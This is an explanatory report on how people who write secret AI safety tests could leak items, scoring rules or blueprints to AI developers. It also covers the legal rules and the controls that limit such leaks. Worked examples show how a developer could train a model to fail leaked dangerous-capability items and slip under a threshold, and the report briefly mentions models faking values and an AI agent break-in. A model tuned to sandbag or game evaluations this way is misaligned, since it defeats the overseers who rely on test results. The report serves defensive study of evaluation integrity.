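# How staff and contractors can leak secret AI safety tests to AI developers

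## What people who write AI tests know, and why it is valuable to developers

AI safety tests are sets of questions and tasks that measure whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. Developers, the companies that build the models, run many of these tests themselves. Governments and independent organisations also test models, and they often keep some of their material secret because a developer that had the questions could train its model to do well on them.

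Keeping a test secret depends on the people who write its questions and tasks (called "items" in examinations), decide which answers are correct, and run the test. They all remember some of its contents afterwards. They also have skills that developers pay well for, so developers and the firms that supply them are natural next employers.

### Why testing bodies keep some tests secret

If a language model's training text includes a test's items and answers, the model can score well by recalling them, and the score stops measuring ability. This has already happened to public tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 public programming problems. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement,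 for at least some of the problems.

Leaked questions can raise a model's score substantially. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that when researchers let ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, keep writing after it had answered a test question, it wrote out more questions from the same test, with the right answers. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. That correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items without the leak, but even a fraction of the roughly 17-point drop would be a large effect.

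CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, keeps some of its tests unpublished. In May 2026 it reported how another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did on them. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite it looked about eight months behind. In software engineering it trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified (74% against 79%) and by 16 points on PortBench, an unreleased test that CAISI wrote (44% against 60%). This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on public items, since the two tests involve different work, but a testing body without unpublished tests would have had little chance of noticing the gap.

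A developer may also want its model to look weaker than it is on tests of dangerous capabilities. The UK's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gives the risk of manipulation as the reason for keeping its methods confidential. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions the concern that somebody might rig future systems to fail particular test tasks.

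Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in Volkswagen's cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect the official test, and weakened the pollution controls whenever it did not detect one. Those inputs matched the parameters of the official procedure, and Bucknall and colleagues suspect that Volkswagen could not have built such precise software without knowing the procedure in detail. They point out that cheating would be easier for an AI developer, which usually knows when a test is under way and still controls the model. Another reason they give for secrecy is that test items about subjects such as cyberattacks can be harmful in themselves.

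### What an insider takes along

Exact items and their answers are the most obvious thing to leak. How much of them one person can remember depends on the format. Somebody who spent a month reviewing short questions will probably remember the gist of dozens. A long task, in which the model works on a computer for hours, comes with files and checking code that nobody memorises, but one sentence may be enough to describe its central trick.

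An insider may also know which models the testing body will examine next, when, and with which test items. AISI treats at least part of this as sensitive, since it gives a separate code name to each main AI company and to each round of testing before a release.

Knowing a test's scoring rules and pass marks can help a developer more than knowing the question. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and found that 35.5% had checking code that required particular implementation details and so rejected other working solutions. One problem required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. A better programmer who didn't know about the parameter could well have failed, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes and included it.

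*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a stranger case involving Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work done on a computer, requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task doesn't specify vocal ranges, but the hidden checking code enforces one for each voice. When asked to list its instructions, the model listed all four ranges. During ordinary work, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. How the rules got into the model is unknown, and nothing in the study suggests that a person leaked them. The case does show that a model can pick up grading rules and repeat them as if they were part of the question.

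The test blueprint sets out the topics a test covers, the kinds of item it uses, the scoring rules and the pass mark. A developer who has the blueprint but none of the items can commission imitations of them to train on. Practitioners call this "benchmaxxing" and distinguish it from training on the items themselves.

Test writers also know how to write good test items. AISI advises them to make each question original enough that a model can't simply look it up or recall it, and to provide grading guidance specific enough for an automated marker to apply. Developers need the same skill for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well, so a training task, like a test item, needs both a problem and a way to grade it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research group Epoch AI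 and heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and four to five times more for exclusive deals. They also cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on such material. One interviewee thought the people best at writing these tasks are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

The kinds of knowledge differ in ways that matter for any attempt to protect them.

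| What the person knows | How long it stays useful | Can it travel in memory? | Can a contract identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact items and answers | Until the testing body retires them | Short items yes, long tasks only in outline | Yes, item by item |
| Which items or models come next, and when | Until the test has run | Easily | Yes, with dates |
| Scoring rules and pass marks | Until someone revises them | Mostly | Yes, if the contract lists them |
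| Test blueprint | Possibly years, across several sets of items | Yes, in outline | Partly; much of it shades into general knowledge of the field |
| Skill of writing items | A career | It is the person's own ability | Hardly |

How quickly exact items lose their value depends on whether developers want a high or a low score on the test. When they want a high score, much of the loss comes from ordinary progress, since there isn't much point in stealing the answer to a question that your model can already solve. Leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, in eight months, as OpenAI noted in a later post. On a dangerous-capability test, the more a model can really do, the more a developer that wanted to hide this would gain from knowing the items. A testing body that keeps using old items of that kind should not count on their losing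 value over time.

### How the knowledge reaches a developer

Developers can get this knowledge most simply by hiring someone from a testing body. The new employee brings everything in the table, including the skill, which is usually why they were hired. This is one direction of the "revolving door", the term used in other regulated industries for the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates.

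A move to a contractor is less visible than a move to a developer and may spread the knowledge further. Barber and Denain found that the same companies build tasks for training and for benchmarking, and one employee estimated that demand for training tasks was ten to twenty times the demand for benchmarks. These companies can also sell a task to several developers at once. If someone who wrote secret test items writes training tasks at such a company a few months later, several developers may train on that person's ideas, even though the person never worked for any of them.

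Some people work for a test maker and a developer at the same time. Experts who write test items are often specialists with a main job elsewhere, and the work itself does not prevent them from also taking a commission from a developer. Because they do not leave one job for the other, there is no exit interview and no obvious time to remind them of their duty of confidentiality.

Former colleagues also stay in touch, and they can easily share a pass mark or a date in conversation, though 200 items would be difficult. Leaks by this route and the others can be unintentional. For example, someone who has to write forty good cybersecurity tasks by Friday will reuse ideas that have worked before.

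Tests can also leak through the developer's own servers. A testing body that can't run a model itself has to send the items to those servers, where the developer could record them. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what they receive, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider can verify it. AISI has asked for guarantees against logging. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report of a puzzle-based reasoning competition, separates 120 "semi-private" tasks that have already gone through commercial servers from 120 that have not. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the competition, requires zero-retention agreements from every developer it tests, accepts that some tasks may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the test about once a year. CAISI avoided the problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it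 work, so CAISI could run it on cloud machines it chose. Testers can't normally do this with closed models, which include most of the strongest.

A model's oddly high or low score on secret test items does not show where a leak came from. The source may have been a former employee or the last time the testing body ran the test.

### How far a leak can move a score

A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

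observed score = (1 − k)p + kq

Here k is the share of the test's items that the developer knows, p is the model's true success rate, and q is its success rate on the known items after training. Exam statisticians work with the special case in which q is 100%. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) models preknowledge, which means knowing some of a test's content before taking it, by assuming that the examinee always answers a leaked item correctly, whatever their ability. A student would have little reason to want a lower q, but an AI developer might want one.

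Take a dangerous-capability test with 200 items, where a model that solves more than 35% is over the limit. The model's true rate is 40%, so it ought to fail. The developer knows 40 items (k = 0.2) and trains the model until it solves only 5% of them:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

The model passes. Now suppose that the testing body has an item bank, the full stock from which it draws tests, of 400 items, and that it uses all of them. The same 40 items are now a tenth of the total:

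0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5%

This time the model does not pass. Setting the score equal to the limit L and solving for k gives the share of items a developer would need in order to pass, (p − L)/(p − q). In this example the share is one-seventh, or 29 items out of 200 and 58 out of 400. For a model with a true rate of 60%, it rises to 45%, or 91 items out of 200. A small leak is therefore mainly a danger for models near the limit. Knowing the limit also helps a developer, who can then tamper with just 29 items and leave the rest alone, so that the result looks less odd.

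These are expected scores, and actual scores vary by chance. If items are independent and have the stated odds, a model with a true rate of 40% has about a one in twelve chance of getting under the limit on the 200-item test without the leak, and about a three in four chance with it. On the 400-item test, the leak raises its chances from about 2% to 28%, which is better for the testing body but still risky.

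A bigger item bank also helps only if the choice of items for each test stays secret. Suppose the testing body draws 200 of its 400 items for each test. If an insider passes on 40 items at random from the bank, about 20 of them will appear on the test. But an insider who knows which items were drawn can pass on 40 that will all appear, which brings the expected score back to 33%.

On many safety tests, such as those measuring how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, the developer wants a high score instead of a low one. If the developer knows 40 of the 200 items and q is 95%, the same model scores 51% instead of 40%. A testing body therefore has to check for leaks that raise scores as well as leaks that lower them.

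### Experiments with leaked items and imitations

The formula assumes that training on the known items doesn't affect a model's performance on the others. The value of a large item bank depends on whether that's true, and two experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and openly published training data. They split MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, into two halves of 125 items and gave the model extra training on one half, with worked solutions. Its score rose from 66% to 87.9% on the half it had trained on and to 87.3% on the half it had never seen. Training on close imitations with the same underlying logic worked as well as training on exact copies. Training on text that only resembled the items had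 almost no effect. Scores on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, though the model was guessing on that test anyway.

In a more realistic version with a smaller share of imitations, the researchers mixed 500 of them, four for each of the 125 items, into 10,000 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the imitations.

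The effect did not appear on every test. On ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, exact copies raised scores on unseen items by 6.5 points, but imitations barely helped and one kind made the model worse. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, exact copies raised scores on the seen half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4, while imitations raised both by 7 to 9. Both results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained many ZebraLogic items and near-copies of every MBPP item.

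Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, got a quite different result. They trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but at around 100, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the gain vanished, because the models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect.

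The results are probably compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues planted bare copies of test items early in the training of models too small to do much mathematics. Spiesberger and colleagues gave a competent model worked reasoning late in its training. Their result deserves more weight here because their method is closer to what a developer with leaked items would do, although both teams used models far smaller than the ones testing bodies worry about.

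If training does spill over to unseen items, the worked example looks worse for the testing body. In the 400-item bank, the model's 36.5% falls below the limit as soon as its rate on the unseen items drops by 1.7 points. Blueprints also become more valuable, because developers can train on imitations instead of the original items. However, both experiments trained models to do better, not to fail selectively, so the 5% in the example is an assumption, and it is not known how far deliberate failure spreads to unseen items.

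Leaked items can change the result of a safety test with a fixed limit even when they don't change how models rank, because the result depends on the absolute score. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that leaked items raise most of their scores by similar amounts, so their ranking usually stays the same.

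### Four controls

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a person promises not to reveal specified information. It suits information the parties can specify (test items, dates, scoring rules and pass marks), and it applies however the signer might reveal that information, including through a second job or a chat with an old colleague. It is much less effective at protecting a test blueprint that someone half remembers, and it does almost nothing to restrict the use of skills.

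A cooling-off period bars people from certain jobs or work for a set time after they leave a regulator or, in this case, a testing body. It applies to people who move to a developer, and to those who move to a contractor if the rule mentions contractors. It gives their knowledge time to become outdated, so it works best for timetables and for test items that the testing body replaces in the meantime. If the items aren't replaced, a year's wait only delays the leak by a year. A cooling-off period also doesn't address people who work for the testing body and a developer at the same time.

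Compartmentalization means dividing secret material so that each person sees only the part their work requires, which caps k in the formula. If ten writers each produce 40 items for a bank of 400 and never see one another's, one departure exposes a tenth of the bank, whichever route the person takes. Two writers would have to leave for the same developer to expose a fifth. AISI does something similar, with separate groups, named lists and need-to-know access. Good records of who saw what also let a testing body compare a model's score on one leaver's items with its score on the rest, which in the worked example would be 5% against 40%. Compartmentalization protects the blueprint less well, because at least a few people have to know all of it.

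A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may have access to classified information. Clearances help protect the classified US benchmark by screening people before they see any of it, whichever part they will handle. They are meant to prevent deliberate disclosure by any route, but can't do much to stop an honest former employee who now writes training tasks from reusing an idea without remembering that it came from the test.

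## Staff moves between AI testing bodies and AI developers

The UK, the US and the European Union each have a public body that tests AI models, and people have moved between these bodies and developers in both directions. There is no public record of any of these people giving secret test content to a developer. But most of the laws that apply to people who leave government would not stop a former official from helping a developer prepare for a test.

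### Testing bodies in the UK, the US and the EU

In May 2026 AISI had £360 million in government funding and about 100 employees, who came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. These figures come from *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. AISI has no regulatory power and doesn't receive information about how the leading models are trained. It publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies.

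Those companies include the ones AISI tests. When AISI's red team (staff who act as attackers) gets around a model's safeguards, it tells the developer, which tries to fix the problem. AISI and its US counterpart have both worked this way with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies in turn gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Testers therefore share some of what they know with developers as part of the job. A tester who joins OpenAI after a year of explaining attacks to its engineers needs to know exactly what they must still keep secret, such as unused test items and pass marks.

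The US body began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still within the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If each employee costs $250,000 with overheads, CAISSI's budget would pay for 40 people.

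The US centre, which already kept tests such as PortBench unpublished, has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. Congress started asking why in August 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the administration has also declined to release its AI security framework. This secrecy makes test content harder to get, but it also leaves outsiders with no results in which to spot a suspicious score.

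The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it has no separate budget as an agency would. In 2024 the Commission planned to give it more than 140 staff, but they include lawyers and economists, so the number isn't comparable with AISI's 100. Unlike AISI, the office has legal powers. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

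Little is public about the AI Office's own tests, and some of the people who know its methods work for other organizations. METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the office on assessing that risk. AISI also funds METR and has a partnership with it.

### Who has moved

No one seems to have counted how many staff move between AI testing bodies and AI developers. The closest study, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, covers 27 former chief AI officers of the US government and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Those officers were not testers, so the evidence on testers consists of individual cases.

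Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the US institute, is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's profile *Elizabeth Kelly*. The institute had arranged to test Anthropic while Kelly was director, from early 2024 to February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their release, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. A director is more likely to know a test's plan and timetable than its individual items, and nothing public shows what Kelly had read. Any items from early 2025 would matter now only if the centre still uses them.

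Geoffrey Irving has moved from a developer to a testing body and then to a new nonprofit. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes leaving DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for AISI in December 2023, starting work there in April 2024, and becoming its chief scientist. Irving advised on subjects including the statistics of evaluations and "capability elicitation", the techniques for getting a model to show the most it can do. The job later covered most of AISI's research teams. This suggests that Irving knows AISI's methods very well, although the account doesn't mention access to particular test items.

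Irving's next employer is a new organisation, not a developer. It is for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Irving will also remain an adviser to AISI, so it would be hard to say when a cooling-off period should start.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then changed its mind. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose somebody else. On either account, Burns had hardly any time to read test material.

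The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and did not come from a developer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. The centre has had no permanent head since. Rapid turnover is itself a risk to secrecy, since each new director may need to see the plans.

The British case that drew the most attention in 2026 involved a research funder rather than a testing body. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, and had been the prime minister's AI adviser until 2025. Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026 to lead its work with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that Clifford meant to keep the ARIA post and that an MP called this a "clear conflict of interest".

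Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA five days after taking a job at Anthropic, saying that the new role should not distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had already reviewed and cleared the arrangement. None of this coverage connects Clifford with secret tests. But the case shows that an official check can let someone hold a public post and a developer's job at once, and specialists who write test items part-time may well want to do the same.

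Researchers below senior leadership also move between testing bodies and developers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper about catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, lists Tomek Korbak at AISI, Mikita Balesni at the independent evaluator Apollo Research, and Joe Benton at Anthropic. By autumn 2026, Korbak and Balesni had both worked for OpenAI, and METR listed Benton among its technical staff. It is not publicly known what secret test content any of them had seen.

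Two other senior figures at AISI have stayed in government. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and has returned there, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, worked on governance at OpenAI before joining AISI and became its vice-chair in September 2026.

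### No documented leak so far

As of December 2026, no public court ruling, official finding or major news report identifies a former employee of AISI, the US centre or the AI Office who gave secret test content to a developer. This is only weak evidence that no such leak has happened. The bodies are at most about three years old, so few people have left them. A leaked item would show up only as an odd score, and neither the leaker nor the developer would have reason to come forward.

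The closest thing to a public leak dispute concerns information that may have gone from a developer to a tester. In October 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says the stated reason was communication with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In their letter, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI has not explained what it thinks they gave away, so it is impossible to judge who is right.

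Employers can act much more easily against a current employee than a former one. In this case, OpenAI could investigate and dismiss its own staff, but a testing body that suspects a former employee can do neither and has to rely on the law or a contract.

### What the law stops a former tester from doing

A test author could leave a testing body in June, join a developer in July, and advise its training team on which kinds of task to practise, without copying any files or contacting the old employer.

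| Rule | Does it bind people who have left? | Can it block the new job? | Does it stop the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 18 U.S.C. 207 | Yes | No | No |
| US: 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Doubtful | No | Not if the advice is about the government's own items |
| US: ethics rule on non-public information | No | No | Only before the author leaves |
| UK: Business Appointment Rules | Yes, for up to two years | It can delay it | On paper |
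| UK: Official Secrets Act 1989 | Yes, indefinitely | No | Only if it discloses damaging information in certain fields |
| EU: Staff Regulations, Article 16 | Yes, for two years | Yes | Yes, if the Commission forbids the job |
| EU: Staff Regulations, Article 17 | Yes, indefinitely | No | Only if it discloses non-public information |
| EU: AI Act, Article 78 | Probably | No | Only if it discloses confidential information |

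Section 207 of title 18 of the US Code is the main federal law on what former officials may do for a new employer. It permanently bars them from contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence it on a specific case they personally and substantially worked on. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old department about anything. Both rules restrict only contact with the government, and the Office of Government Ethics' regulation on the law expressly allows behind-the-scenes help, so the author in the example does not violate section 207.

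Congress went further for trade and treaty negotiations. For a year after leaving government, an official who worked on one may not even use restricted information to advise others about it. A similar clause for secret tests would cover the example.

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for federal employees to disclose certain confidential information they learned at work. It protects information about companies and other private parties, such as trade secrets and processes, so it would apply to a federal tester who told OpenAI how an unreleased Anthropic model works. Test questions written by government staff don't fit that description well, though a contractor's questions might. The Act applies to a person "being an officer or employee", so it is doubtful that prosecutors could use it against someone who disclosed information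 after leaving the government.

The federal ethics rule on non-public information comes closest to addressing the problem. Employees may not allow improper use of such information for anyone's private interest, "whether through advice or recommendation" or by knowingly disclosing it. This describes the example almost exactly, but the rule binds only current employees. It is still useful in an employee's last weeks on the job, when a developer may already have made an offer. A separate law, section 208, requires federal employees who are negotiating for a job to stay out of official matters that affect the prospective employer's finances.

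After leaving the job, a US test writer is bound mainly by a confidentiality agreement, if there is one. A writer who takes files could also be charged with stealing government property, but prosecuting someone for passing on a remembered question would be much harder. Stricter laws cover classified material, such as the benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

In the UK, the Business Appointment Rules require civil servants to get permission before taking certain jobs for up to two years after they leave. Junior staff, who probably write most of the test items, have to apply only if the job raises a particular concern, for example if they have dealt with the new employer in their official role. The government can impose a waiting period. A standard condition also bars former staff from using privileged information from their government work to benefit the new employer, which would cover advice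 given privately.

The rules are weakly enforced. They carry no criminal penalty, and nobody routinely checks what former officials tell their new colleagues. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) handled the most senior cases but could not punish anyone. The government then closed it and moved its civil service cases to the Civil Service Commission. Departments still decide cases for lower grades, so the change makes little difference to most people who know test items.

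The Official Secrets Act 1989 carries a penalty of up to two years in prison and applies to former officials and government contractors as well as current ones. For most of them, it is an offence to make a damaging disclosure about security and intelligence, defence or international relations, or to disclose information likely to lead to a crime. A test question about making anthrax might well qualify, but the pass mark of a programming test almost certainly would not. The offence also requires a disclosure, and a test author who only tells the training team to spend more time on network attacks may not have disclosed anything a court would recognise as secret.

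EU officials face the strictest rule. Under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations, they must tell their institution about any job they want to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years' work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. The Commission could therefore stop an official who wrote a secret safety test from joining an AI developer. But if it doesn't reply within 30 working days, it is treated as having consented, so someone in the AI Office has to notice the conflict before then.

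Article 17 forbids officials to disclose non-public information they received through their work, even after they leave. The Commission can discipline former officials, including by withholding part of their pension. Losing part of a pension is a serious threat to a career official, but not to a 30-year-old engineer who spent three years at the Commission on a contract.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain in doing so confidential, partly to protect inspections, investigations and audits. It should therefore cover outside experts, to whom the Staff Regulations don't apply. It is less clear whether the article covers test items that people wrote themselves, because they may not count as having "obtained" them. The article also has no penalty of its own for individuals.

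Except for the power to block or delay a job, these rules all depend on showing that someone disclosed or used particular information, so they have the same gaps as an NDA for blueprints and skills.

### Evaluators who work inside developers

Since October 2026 some evaluators have worked in the offices of the companies they evaluate. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes among its conditions for independence that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce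 and Goodfire.

Neither company is known to have published terms on where these people may work afterwards. The confidentiality measures that METR (2026) describes in detail don't limit later jobs, and they mainly protect developers' secrets. METR sorts information into six levels, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and tells only the researchers directly involved which developer made it. New staff go through a mock interrogation to practise keeping secrets. METR shares its own tasks and methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work.

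METR has reason to prioritize protecting developers' secrets, since developers would stop giving it access if it leaked them. A body that relies on secret test items would have to guard those items at least as closely. Apollo Research also limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical. Its paper *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it, but has no rule about going to work for one later.

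Embedded evaluators also learn things that a rival developer would like to know. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The METR staff who saw that evidence still know it, so Anthropic has its own reason to care whether they join a competitor.

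A move to the host company is the bigger risk to the secrecy of tests. Six people who spend months working alongside Anthropic's staff are obvious candidates for its vacancies, and Anthropic has no commercial reason to object. The equipment is also a risk, because anything METR writes on an Anthropic computer is on a machine that Anthropic controls. METR allows only devices it has approved to access most of its own systems, which should help if its staff keep test material there.

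Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined, and no equivalent law applies to AI evaluators.

### The argument over hiring from developers

Testing bodies want people with developer experience because the work is hard to do without it. AISI's red team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot despite its safeguards, and people who have built such systems have an advantage in finding their weak points. Anthropic similarly says that outside evaluators have to understand how a test can mislead them, for instance because a model is only pretending to have the values its developer wants. A government that refused to hire from developers would avoid some conflicts of interest, but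 it would have to take more of the developers' claims on trust.

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year. The Star reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some called a government "tour of duty". When those tours end, the companies that made the offers will probably still be hiring, so AISI has to assume that many of the people who know its tests will one day work for a developer.

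Nonprofits can get closer to developers' pay. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but a nonprofit has no shares to offer, and shares can be worth far more than the salary. Ian Hogarth, the investor who cofounded and now chairs AISI, invested early in Anthropic and sold the stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion seemed possible. Even though later investment would have diluted the stake, selling it may well have cost Hogarth more than any salary AISI could pay.

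Critics think AI testing bodies and developers are already too close. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

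METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties. It refuses money from AI companies and their employees but accepts free use of their models. The objection about authority is harder to answer, and it also applies to governments. In September 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, which had no power to require it. A testing body that needs a developer's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, whether or not its staff used to work there.

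Irving's insider account supports part of the critics' case. Before joining AISI, Irving believed that most worthwhile safety research was best done inside a developer. Irving now calls this "a bad take", attributes it partly to "AI lab blinders", and says that safety work inside the companies tends to stay within a fairly narrow range of strategies. A testing body that hires mainly from developers may produce tests that reflect the same narrow range, and developers could then guess much of their design without a leak.

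Secrecy and independence need different rules, though debate about staff moves often obscures this. Staff who leave a testing body for a developer can take secret test content with them. Those who arrive from a developer bring no such content, but they may be too friendly to their former employer. Burns's removal, if the reported reason is right, addressed only independence. Selling shares, as Hogarth did, also helps with independence but does nothing to prevent a later leak.

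A cooling-off period would address the departures but make recruitment harder. Suppose a researcher could earn £1 million a year at a developer. Working at AISI for two years on its maximum salary of £145,000 would cost them £1.71 million in lost pay. If a one-year ban then forced them to take another job at £145,000, the total would rise to £2.57 million. AISI could compensate people for the extra year, but for this researcher that would cost £855,000, nearly six times its maximum salary. Restricting the ban to the few people who know the whole blueprint or the items currently in use would be cheaper, but that is only possible if the testing body has kept everyone else from seeing them.

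## The classified US benchmark and what a security clearance adds

The US government protects one of its AI tests far more strictly than the others. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, meaning roughly how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Anyone who sees its classified contents needs a security clearance, must promise in writing to keep them secret for life, and can go to prison for passing them on.

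### What Executive Order 14409 protects

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was skilled at exploiting software flaws. This alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump signed the order less than two months later.

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which does signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting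 other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early. Section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence.

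The order makes the government's access to covered models subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". Because this clause is about access to models, the insider risk it covers is that a government employee might steal or leak a developer's model. The finished framework seems to address the same risk. Axios reported that it limits which employees can use a model and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs. If the government runs that storage, testers can at least avoid sending test items to a developer's servers.

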